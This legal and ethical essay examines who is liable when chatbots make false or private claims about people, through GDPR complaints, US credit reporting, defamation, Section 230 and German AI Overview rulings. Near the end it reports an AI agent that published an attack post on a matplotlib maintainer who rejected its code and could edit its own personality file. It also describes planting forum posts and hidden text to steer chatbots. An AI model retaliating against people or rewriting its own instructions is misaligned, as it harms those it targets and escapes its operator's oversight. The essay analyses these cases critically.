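The Austrian digital rights group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and train its model further until it produces accurate results about him. It also asks that OpenAI restrict its use of his data during the investigation and notify everyone who received the output, and it suggests a fine.

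OpenAI had answered Holmen's complaint with what noyb calls a "template-answer". It said publicly that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In the announcement *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer makes the claim, because it now searches the web when someone asks who a person is. But noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model.

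Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation. He typed the question himself and the complaint names no other reader, so he could not show publication. He describes a fear that someone might read the answer and believe it. Article 5 does not require publication, so the lack of a second reader doesn't defeat his complaint.

Twenty months later, in late November 2026, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending. The last entry, from June 2025, recorded that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin. In the complaint, noyb had tried to avoid this outcome by arguing that the Dublin office mostly handled sales and that OpenAI made its decisions about the model in the United States.

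An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, took a similar route. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, it has been with a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission since January 2025. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI, groups its data protection observations under six headings, which include transparency and automated decisions but not accuracy.

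Italy came closest to a ruling. Its regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI in March 2023, and the regulator's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists inaccurate personal data among the concerns behind that order. The 2024 decision fined OpenAI €15 million, but for other breaches, such as having no established legal basis for training on personal data. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because OpenAI had acquired its Irish establishment before the regulator's decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

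The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI. It adds that the emergency order had quick practical effects, including a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, raises the more troubling possibility that no regulator can act on breaches that ended before the Irish establishment existed. The Rome court never explained how Ireland could acquire power over that earlier conduct.

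### Whether generated text can be inaccurate data

A developer could argue that a false answer is not inaccurate data. Article 5 measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing, as Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explain in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*. They cite *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script. A candidate's wrong answers can be accurate personal data, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot's purpose is to generate plausible text, a false but plausible sentence about Marta Lind serves that purpose.

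A taskforce of European data protection authorities accepted part of this in a preliminary report in May 2024. William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report* says the taskforce acknowledged that the purpose of the processing was to train the model, not to provide accurate information. But the taskforce also thought users were likely to take the answers as factually accurate, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. It concluded that telling users about the risk was "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports.

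The taskforce's conclusion is the better one for an answer that somebody reads. An employer who asks a chatbot about Marta Lind wants to learn about her, not to test what the chatbot can write, as an examiner tests a candidate's knowledge by marking a script.

This holds even though the model works with probabilities. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, because it includes the uncertainty. But the claim "A court convicted her of embezzlement" expresses no uncertainty, and the employer who reads it never sees the model's probabilities.

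Answer C, that colleagues find her evasive, raises the separate question of whether an opinion can be inaccurate. Some commentators on the GDPR say it can't, because an opinion depends on interpretation. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius disagree, because some ways of interpreting facts are more reliable than others. A doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using an unsound method, whether or not the ribs were broken. They define an opinion as a claim reached by interpreting known facts, and distinguish it from a fiction, which is not based on facts.

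On this view, Marta Lind could ask what answer C is based on. If no colleague ever said anything like it, the company couldn't defend the sentence as an opinion. That would give her more protection than defamation law, which probably doesn't cover answer C. But this is an argument by two scholars, who noted that no court had addressed the question.

The GDPR also changes who has to produce the evidence. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he could not show what a careful developer would have done. Under the GDPR, as William Fry notes, the controller has to demonstrate that its measures are effective. A false answer is not automatically a breach, since controllers only have to take reasonable steps. The Holmen complaint is weak on this point because it alleges a violation based on the false output without naming a step that OpenAI failed to take.

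### What counts as a correction

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the GDPR's accuracy principle assumes errors that somebody can locate and fix. A clerk can correct a wrong date of birth in a school's personnel file, for example, but Answer A has no entry to correct because the model generates the false claim of a conviction again each time.

Regulators and campaigners disagree about whether a model contains personal data. In a discussion paper that *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) reproduces, Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that it doesn't. On this view, people can't demand changes to the model itself, but they can demand access to the system's inputs and outputs, or have them corrected or erased. The campaign group noyb treats the model as a store of data that may need complete retraining to remove an error. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators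 together, decided in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model.

The dispute matters more to developers than to Marta Lind, because retraining a model is expensive. An employer sees only the model's output, and she has rights over that output whichever view is correct.

In the date-of-birth case, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce as observing that OpenAI suggests erasure to people when correction isn't technically feasible. According to noyb, this only hides the error.

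Whether blocking is enough depends on the claim. Blocking a wrong date of birth doesn't correct it, because the chatbot still doesn't give the true one. An invented conviction has no true version to substitute, so if the chatbot stopped generating answer A in any wording, Marta Lind would have most of what a correction could give her. For answer D, she would need a correction stating that the allegation is false, because the forum posts stay online and the employer may find them anyway.

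Blocking an answer also does not correct it for people who have already read it. Article 19 requires controllers to tell recipients about a correction or erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that keeps logs could in principle notify the employer, which might help Marta Lind more than any change to the model.

Fully correcting false claims about a person can reduce their privacy. To give accurate results about Holmen, OpenAI would have to hold accurate information about a man who never sought attention. To stop confusing Marta Lind with her namesake, it might need to know her employer or age. For most private individuals, it is better for a chatbot to report that it has no reliable information about them than to have a correct biography.

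Answers B and F are both true, so the accuracy principle doesn't exclude them, but other parts of the GDPR treat them differently. Article 9 forbids the processing of health data except on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the person plainly having made the fact public. A company would need one of those grounds for answer B, on Marta Lind's treatment for alcohol dependence. Article 9 doesn't cover the civil court order in answer F, but Lind could ask for its erasure. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a Spanish man could have links to notices about his debts removed from search results for his name. Those notices were 16 years old, though. A recent order to repay money is highly relevant to a bookkeeping job, and the right to erasure gives way where freedom of information requires it.

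### The American law on reports about people

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated some of the reports that firms sell about private people. Insurers and employers used to buy reports from firms such as the Retail Credit Company (later renamed Equifax), whose investigators asked neighbours about a person's drinking, housekeeping and morals. The Act covers such reports as well as credit files. Its definition of a "consumer report" includes information on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that a firm supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs.

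A firm that sells these reports must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If the subject disputes an entry, the firm has to investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If Marta Lind disputed a conviction, the firm would have to verify it or delete the entry, so she would not have to prove that she was never convicted.

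The Act also deals with claims that the subject never sees. An employer needs the subject's written permission before buying a report about her, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The table shows how the Act would treat the six answers if a screening firm had supplied them.

| Answer | Effect of the Act on a screening firm |
|---|---|
| A. Invented embezzlement conviction | The firm must delete it after a dispute, because no court record can verify it. |
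| B. Past treatment for alcohol dependence | The firm needs her specific consent to give an employer medical information, which must also be relevant to the job. |
| C. "Colleagues find her evasive." | If the remark came from an interview, the firm must try to confirm it with a second, independent source, unless the first was the best possible one. |
| D. "Forum posts allege she took money." | The firm would struggle to verify anonymous posts if she disputed them. |
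| E. A namesake's conviction | Matching people by name alone probably breaches the accuracy duty. |
| F. Recent court order to repay funds | The firm may report it. Most civil judgments drop out after seven years. |

A general chatbot probably falls outside the Act, which applies to firms that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply consumer reports. Companies offer general chatbots for other purposes, such as writing poems and fixing spreadsheets. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a job applicant sued over a database that had wrongly reported a theft conviction. The appeals court ruled against him because the database's owner had not intended to supply consumer reports and had taken real steps to stop customers from using it for hiring.

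A disclaimer alone may not keep a company outside the Act. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act, even though Spokeo had stated in its terms of use that it was not a consumer reporting agency. So the Act could well cover a chatbot sold for checking job applicants. An employer who asks a general chatbot the same question doesn't need Marta Lind's permission or have to give her a copy of the answer, which gives careless employers a reason to prefer the less regulated tool.

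### Errors that nobody has seen

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, and the dealer ran a credit check. The report from TransUnion, one of the large credit agencies, carried an alert that his name was a potential match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her name.

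Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue in federal court over the accuracy of their files. During the period the lawsuit covered, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders. The Court found that these people had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation, even if they had not lost a loan. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed inside the company, and the majority compared them to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

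The four dissenters thought Congress had given each of these people a personal right to a carefully kept file, and that violating it was enough for a lawsuit. They also argued that a false terrorist alert held by a company whose business is selling its files is more dangerous than a letter in a drawer. The majority replied that a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop the practice but doesn't by itself justify damages.

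Answer E is the same kind of mistake, but until somebody asks the question, a chatbot's error is even further from concrete harm. TransUnion had a false alert on file for each person, while a model has only a tendency to generate a false statement. If Marta Lind showed that the model named her as a criminal in 2% of test runs, she would have evidence of a risk but probably no federal claim for damages. Holmen, whose complaint mentions no reader other than himself, would face the same obstacle.

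The ruling doesn't bar every claim over an unseen error, because it concerns federal courts and state courts can set their own rules on who may sue. It also doesn't exclude people merely because they don't know that somebody read a false claim about them. If the employer received answer E, Marta Lind is in the same position as the 1,853, whether or not she has found out. The Court also rejected TransUnion's defence that "potential match" was literally true, because a misleading alert could do much the same harm as a false one. This reasoning may help people a chatbot describes with a hedge such as "may have been convicted".

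EU law is more generous to people in Holmen's position. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that emotional harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year it held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused after a data breach can count as harm.

### Privacy law and the size of the audience

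American privacy law began as a complaint about gossip. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that gossip "has become a trade, which is pursued with industry as well as effrontery". They blamed newspapers and the new portable cameras. Defamation law did not cover true statements, so they proposed a separate right against the publication of private matters, under which truth would not be a defence.

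Warren and Brandeis expected the law to ignore most spoken disclosures, which they thought did too little harm to justify limiting speech. Their distinction between gossip as a trade and ordinary conversation works badly for chatbots, because a company sells the service to millions of people but each answer usually goes to one.

Courts later developed their proposal into several legal claims, two of which could apply here. The first, public disclosure of private facts, covers true information if its exposure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate concern with it. Answer B is the most likely to qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) that states may not punish the press for accurately reporting what is in public court records, and the same reasoning would probably protect a chatbot company from liability for Answer F.

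The second claim, false light, covers false and highly offensive portrayals, even if they don't damage anyone's reputation. It could apply to the answer that lists missing school funds and Marta Lind's departure in the same year, because together these true facts suggest a theft. But the Restatement requires the speaker to have known about the false impression or recklessly disregarded it, which is harder to prove than the negligence usually required for defamation. Some states, including Texas and Florida, reject the claim, partly because it overlaps with defamation.

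Both claims also require "publicity", a much stricter requirement than defamation law's "publication". Under the Restatement, the information must reach the public at large, or so many people that it is substantially certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group is not enough, so Marta Lind would normally lose if a chatbot told only the employer about her treatment.

Some courts relax the requirement when the few people who learn the information have a special relationship with the subject. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an Illinois appeals court allowed a claim by a woman whose employer had allegedly told her co-workers about her mastectomy. Marta Lind could ask a court to extend the exception to prospective employers, since they have power over applicants. That would be a large extension, because Miller saw her co-workers every day and the employer is a single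 stranger.

It is harder to decide whether repeated chatbot answers give a private fact publicity. A newspaper does so when it prints the fact for 500 readers. A chatbot that tells 500 people in separate conversations spreads the fact just as widely, though each answer reaches only one person. It would make sense to count those answers together when the company uses one system and the claim comes from a stable source. Occasional answers that differ in content are more like separate remarks. The AI Overview on a search page is closer to a newspaper because anyone who types the name may see it, but few people will ever type the name of a school bookkeeper.

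### Zimmerman's defence of gossip

The law professor Diane Zimmerman argued in *Requiem for a Heavyweight* (1983) that courts should stop letting people sue over the disclosure of true private facts. In her view, gossip deserves protection as speech because it is one of the main ways people learn how others live and what their community will accept. A judge who decides that a true fact is of no legitimate public concern is deciding what people may discuss. She also thought that nobody had found a clear test for this, and pointed out that plaintiffs had won very few cases in the century since Warren and Brandeis.

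Her argument is strong against a broad right to suppress true statements. Someone who hears a staffroom conversation about a colleague's recovery from alcohol dependence might learn that recovery is possible, or that the school treats people decently when they ask for help. A judge has no good way to separate that conversation from a spiteful one that contains the same facts.

Zimmerman's argument is less persuasive for an employer's private query. The employer who receives answer B learns nothing about how a community lives and discusses nothing with anyone. Zimmerman could reply that the employer still has an interest in true information, and that people who want to hide their past shouldn't be able to use the law to do it. But that reply would be an equal objection to the Fair Credit Reporting Act's limits on medical information. Those limits apply to firms that sell reports for particular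 decisions, and they leave friends, neighbours and newspapers free to talk. A similar rule for chatbots could restrict what a hiring product reveals about someone's health without making it unlawful for a colleague to mention it.

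## Who is responsible when a claim is repeated

Answer D, "Forum posts allege she took money", repeats a false allegation that somebody wrote before any chatbot found it. Other people may then pass it on. The table shows one route it could take, in which the employer doesn't use the chatbot but hears about its answer from a friend.

| Link | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forum poster | A former colleague writes anonymously, "Marta Lind took money from the school." |
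| Model developer | A company trains a language model and connects it to web search. |
| Deployer | A jobs website runs its own chatbot on that model, and the chatbot outputs answer D. |
| User | A friend who is helping the employer reads the answer and phones: "Apparently she took money." |
| Employer | The employer hires someone else and tells the office manager why. |
| New web page | The office manager writes on a local blog that a bookkeeper called Marta Lind stole from a school. |
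| Next model | Another company's chatbot finds the forum and the blog, and outputs that "several sources" report a theft. |

By the end, the allegation has lost its qualifier and one person's lie looks like two independent reports.

### Why "I only repeated it" fails

Under section 578 of the Restatement, a person who repeats a defamatory statement "is subject to liability as if he had originally published it". The friend therefore can't defend the phone call by proving that the chatbot gave the answer, because the claim that has to be true is that Lind took the money. Naming the source or expressing doubt about the story doesn't help either. Courts do read a statement as a whole, though, so "someone has posted a silly lie about Marta" may not make anyone think less of her.

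Without this rule, anyone could safely spread an accusation by starting with "people say", and the original speaker might be impossible to find. Repetition also brings the claim to new people, often with more authority. The employer might ignore an anonymous post but listen to a friend. That is also the moral case against the friend, who could have checked the story or kept quiet. The case is weaker when someone has a good reason to mention that an accusation exists. A friend who told Lind about the posts would be doing her a favour, and telling only her would not count as publication.

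A person who repeats a claim isn't automatically liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove fault and overcome any privilege. The friend may have the same conditional privilege as a neighbour who answers the employer's question, but the office manager would have trouble claiming one for a public blog post.

Under Section 576, the forum poster who first made the claim is liable for harm caused by its repetition if he intended or authorised the repetition, or should reasonably have expected it. He is also liable if the person who repeated it was privileged, so the friend's privilege would not protect him. Someone who posts an accusation under a full name on a public forum should probably now expect search tools to find it.

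The poster is the person most to blame in the chain if he knew the claim was false, but he may be the hardest to sue. He is anonymous, and most states allow only one to three years to sue for defamation, generally starting when a web page first goes online. A chatbot could find the post five years later and repeat it to a new reader, when Lind can no longer sue the poster.

### Bookshops and court reports

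The republication rule has an exception for people who only deliver or transmit someone else's statement. Under section 581, a bookshop or library is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the material is defamatory. A company that runs a chatbot resembles a bookshop in that nobody there reads the answers first, but a bookshop sells the author's words unchanged, while the model behind answer D picked one allegation out of several pages and wrote a new sentence about it. Even if the chatbot only displayed the original post, the company would lose this protection once Lind's complaint gave it reason to know about the problem.

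Another exception covers fair reports of official proceedings. Under section 611, a person may publish an accurate account or fair summary of a court case, even if something said in court was false and defamatory, because the public has an interest in knowing what its courts do. Answer F would qualify, though it doesn't need the exception because it is true. The exception would not cover answer A, because there was no case to report, or answer D, because a forum is not an official proceeding.

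Some courts also protect neutral reports of newsworthy accusations. The leading decision, *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), concerned a prominent organisation's charges against public figures. An anonymous remark about a school bookkeeper involves neither a prominent source nor a public figure.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

In 1996 the US Congress removed much of the republication rule for online content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

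The law protects the forum that hosts the allegation about Lind, even after she complains. A federal appeals court established this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An unknown person had put the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a private individual, in offensive advertisements on an AOL bulletin board. Zeran received many abusive calls and asked AOL to act, but he could not hold the company liable for its slow response.

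Many legal scholars think Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's own sentences, because the company that runs the chatbot is at least partly responsible for creating them. Volokh takes this position in *Large Libel Models?*, and Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the law's main authors, have said they did not mean it to protect generative AI. OpenAI did not use Section 230 as a defence against Walters.

Those who think Section 230 does apply argue that a model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request. They can point to the protection search engines already have for automatically assembled excerpts. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name and found a Google result that seemed to connect him with a sexual offence. The excerpt had joined his name to words from an unrelated case next to his in a list of court decisions. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court held that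 Google was immune.

O'Kroley's problem was very similar to answer E, but Google had displayed copied fragments separated by dots, with no sentence saying that he had done anything. A model that writes "Marta Lind has a criminal conviction" makes the false connection itself, so it is harder to argue that the information came from somebody else.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot closely paraphrases a claim. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. Applying that test to a chatbot means comparing its output with what the poster wrote.

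| Forum post | Chatbot output | Who supplied the accusation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta Lind took money from the school." | The same sentence, in quotation marks | The poster |
| "Marta Lind took money from the school." | "Forum posts allege she took money." | The poster, though the wording is new |
| "Does anyone know if Marta Lind took the money?" | "Forum posts allege she took money." | Partly the model, which turned a question into an allegation |
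| "Somebody took money while Marta Lind worked there." | "She took money." | The model |

The company has a respectable argument for immunity in the second row, because the poster supplied the damaging part. Lind could answer that the company is responsible "in part" for any sentence its model writes. If the company won, it would be responsible for its model's inventions but could go on repeating a real person's lie, even after Lind had shown it was a lie.

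Congress gave forums the same freedom. But on a forum, a reader can see that a stranger wrote the post and that others disagree. A chatbot reduces all of that to one sentence under a company's name, so the moral case for giving it that freedom is weaker.

The developer and the deployer may each try to pass responsibility to the other. The jobs website could argue that the developer's model composed the answer, which would make the developer "another" content provider. That argument is weak if the website told the model to look for warning signs about applicants. Morally, the website is best placed to foresee the harm, because people will obviously use its chatbot to judge candidates, whereas the developer may supply the same model to a recipe service and know little about either use. But only the developer can change how the model treats anonymous accusations by default, so both bear some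 responsibility.

### The user, the employer and the blog

Section 230 protects users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman was immune after she reposted someone else's article attacking a doctor. Suppose the employer's friend pastes answer D unchanged into a Facebook group. If the company counts as an author of the answer, it is exposed to liability, but it is also another content provider, which gives the friend a good claim to immunity. If the words really came from the forum poster, the friend can point to him instead.

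The friend loses this protection by helping to create the accusation, for example by asking a chatbot to "write a post warning parents that Marta Lind is a thief" or by putting the chatbot's answer into stronger words. Section 230 also does not cover the phone call, because it applies to information provided online. The friend could therefore be liable for telling one person by phone but immune after telling 5,000 people on Facebook, although the Facebook post does more harm.

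The employer did not defame Lind by believing the story and rejecting the application, because neither act publishes anything. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) explains that a person who refuses to do business with someone because they believe false AI output is not liable under US defamation law. But the employer could have prevented the whole loss by taking a few minutes to ask Lind about the allegation. Morally, the employer's failure is worse than the friend's, because the employer had the power to decide and the easiest way to check.

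Telling the office manager counts as publication, though it is probably privileged if the manager has a part in hiring. That privilege doesn't cover the blog post. The office manager wrote the post in his own words, so Section 230 doesn't protect him, and he stated a third-hand story as fact.

The next chatbot's output is then a new publication. Its statement that "several sources" report a theft is worse than answer D, because it suggests independent confirmation that doesn't exist. Neither page contained that suggestion, so the company behind this chatbot would find it hard to argue that it merely passed on what others had written. The company could reduce the problem by having the model check whether one page depends on another.

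### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court has directly addressed whether a company speaks for itself when it summarises the web. On 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop making several claims about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

The claims appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It described dubious business practices, listed the marks of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do, including not to pay. It also linked the publishers to other firms with which they had no connection. It cited, among other sources, a law firm's warning about such a firm, but the warning didn't mention the publishers. As in answer E, the overview had attached a bad record to the wrong name.

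The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine doesn't have to check pages before listing them and must act only when somebody reports an obvious violation. Google wanted the same rule applied to its overviews. The Munich court refused because it regarded them as Google's own statements.

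It noted that the text answered the question and arranged the material under new headings instead of listing links. Its main reason was that the overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept responsibility for the results. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources without contacting their authors. People can also search perfectly well without AI summaries, although the internet would be hard to use without search engines.

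The court added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue for some violations, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that took some effort to disprove might stay up.

This last argument is strong for an invented claim such as answer A but weaker for answer D, where Lind could in theory sue the forum poster. The court's treatment of Google's evidence helps her more. Google had cited customers' complaints on review sites to support some of the claims. The court held that Google had adopted those complaints by rewording them as its own statements. It also held that Google had to show the damaging factual claims were true, and that reviews by unknown users did not do so. Anonymous forum posts would be no better as evidence against Lind.

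Unlike the overviews, Answer D attributes the allegation to forum posts, whereas Google's text opened with "Yes". A court could decide that the company therefore did not adopt the claim. But the order against Google covers spreading the claims as well as asserting them, so attribution might not be enough.

### Links, warnings and the appeal

Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could discover the error with more research. German press law already protects people against a misleading headline even when the article inside is accurate, since many readers see only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself, and the court noted that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every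 link.

The Munich court found no indication in the overview that its content might be unreliable, so it didn't decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. In the Georgia case, the user had seen repeated warnings, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Still, under the Munich court's reasoning about self-contained answers, a small notice at the edge of the screen would be a weak defence.

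The judgment also has some bearing on vague claims. The court classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects even harsh opinions. Google still lost, because the opinion rested on the false connection to other firms. The court also gave it less weight than a person's opinion, since an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. If no colleague ever called Marta Lind evasive, she could use the same reasoning against answer C. She would find it harder to challenge an answer that only hints. The publishers lost on one claim because neither overview stated it, and the court would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

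This was an interim order, and Google did not have to pay damages. German law allows a court to stop a false statement without finding that the speaker was careless, so the case offers little guidance on fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google indicated that it would appeal, according to *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* (Becker and Hill, 2026). An appeal in interim proceedings can't go as far as the Federal Court of Justice.

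The claimants were companies, but the court derived their rights from the personality rights that German law gives to individuals, so Marta Lind should have at least as strong a legal basis. But the publishers had emails with the overviews attached, and she probably would not have a copy like that.

### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. PPC Land reports that on 10 September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. The court dismissed the lawsuit, which a surgeon had brought, because the summary was not false. The decision supports the view that Google can be liable, but it rests on competition law, which does not help a private individual such as a bookkeeper looking for a job.

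Two weeks later, a Hamburg court issued an order against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court relied on personality rights, as the Munich court later did. That makes the Hamburg case more relevant to Lind than the Frankfurt one, though this claimant was also an organisation.

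Vetrugno sees the rulings as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI system outputs. That fairly describes their direction, but the Munich and Hamburg orders are both provisional. The Federal Court of Justice may settle more when it considers a May 2026 judgment from the higher court in Hamm. That case concerns unfair competition, so even a clear result might leave questions about private people open.

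### Whose assertion it is

A court can hold a company liable without deciding whether a chatbot asserts anything. Philosophers have tried to settle whether it does because people are normally responsible for what they assert. If a neighbour tells the employer that Marta Lind took money, the employer can ask how he knows, and the neighbour owes an explanation if the claim turns out to be false.

On the most common account, the company is the speaker and the chatbot is its proxy. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes the philosophers Green and Michel, who hold that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them and that people or corporations are ultimately responsible. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology.

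Löhr thinks the account fails for more sophisticated assistants. He imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning from its owner for a year and falsely tells her that the sun is shining. He thinks she can't reasonably blame Amazon for that sentence, because Amazon didn't control or foresee it and had told her that the product would make mistakes while it learned. She also can't blame the chatbot in the ordinary way. Yet she can hardly describe the exchange without treating the sentence as an assertion that somebody should answer for. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

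Löhr sees two options. One is to conclude that the chatbot didn't really assert anything, which would leave people without words for what it does. He prefers the other, which is to widen the idea of responsibility so that it can apply to the chatbot itself.

Some of the philosophers Löhr groups under the proxy account seem closer to the first option. In the passage he quotes, for instance, Butlin and Viebahn doubt that two chatbots could make assertions at all, because losing credibility would not be bad for the chatbots. This also counts against Löhr's preferred solution, since it is unclear what anyone would gain from holding a chatbot responsible if it can't mind losing the employer's trust.

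Löhr's example depends heavily on a product that learns from one owner. The chatbot in Lind's case serves many users, and its developer decides how it searches and what it may output about private people. Löhr also concedes that a company would be responsible for racist or sexist output, even though it did not choose each sentence. The same reasoning seems to apply to a false accusation of theft.

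More importantly, the responsibility he discusses is a speaker's responsibility to a hearer. If the chatbot is wrong about the weather, its user is owed the explanation. Marta Lind took no part in the conversation, and what she is owed doesn't depend on whether anyone asserted anything in it. A company that sends a false accusation to an employer can wrong her even if, strictly speaking, nobody asserted it. Even if there is a gap in responsibility to the hearer, plenty of people should still answer to the person the claim is about.

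Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) offer a better basis for the company's responsibility. They argue that a novelist can't change a book once readers have it, while an AI company can update a chatbot, restrict it and monitor how people use it. They conclude that this continuing control makes the company morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though it can't control every output. They are mainly concerned with harm to users and harm that users cause, and they treat conversations with chatbots as a kind of fiction. An employer who asks a chatbot about a bookkeeper isn't taking part in fiction, but the argument from control doesn't depend on that part of their theory.

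Alternatively, the user may make the assertion by adopting the text. This fits the friend who phones the employer, because the friend is then vouching for the claim. It doesn't explain the chatbot's own answer, since Lind could already have lost the job if the employer had read that answer first.

### Planted gossip

Suppose a rival for the job writes five forum posts about Marta Lind under different names, hoping that a chatbot will find them. Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest and Kevin Roose's hidden text both suggest that this could work. Treating the company behind the chatbot as the only speaker leaves out the rival, who planned the deception. Treating the employer as having adopted the claim would be worse, because the employer was the target of the deception.

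The Restatement gives a more sensible result. Under section 576, the rival is responsible for the harm caused by the repetition as well as for his original posts, because he intended the repetition. The company is less responsible, and how much depends on what it could have done. It can't know that five names belong to one person, but it can foresee that people will plant accusations, and it could decline to repeat anonymous ones about private individuals.

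If the rival only types "Marta Lind is a thief" into a private chat with a chatbot, he probably hasn't published the claim, because no person has received it. The claim also won't normally reach other users unless the company trains on the conversation or the chatbot can post in public. If it does, the rival's intention matters again, though Lind would find it very hard to trace the claim to him.

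### An agent that published an attack

In February 2026, an AI agent wrote and published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act with little supervision. When Shambaugh closed a code change the agent had submitted to matplotlib, it replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice, according to a summary by the programmer Willison (2026).

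Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had reserved this task for beginners. He estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers.

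Shambaugh thought a person might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate when crossed. Alternatively, the behaviour might have developed from the agent's "soul" document, a file describing its personality, which the agent could edit. He thought the difference hardly mattered, because either way one person could now run many such agents that nobody could trace.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. This account comes from an unnamed person with an obvious interest in reducing his own blame. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also warns that people exaggerate what AI agents do by themselves, and gives Moltbook as an example of human activity passing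 for AI behaviour.

If what the operator says is true, this case comes closer to Löhr's gap than an ordinary chatbot does, because the agent could change its own instructions and nobody chose its words. The proxy account is also harder to apply. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and it is hard to name one developer on whose behalf it spoke.

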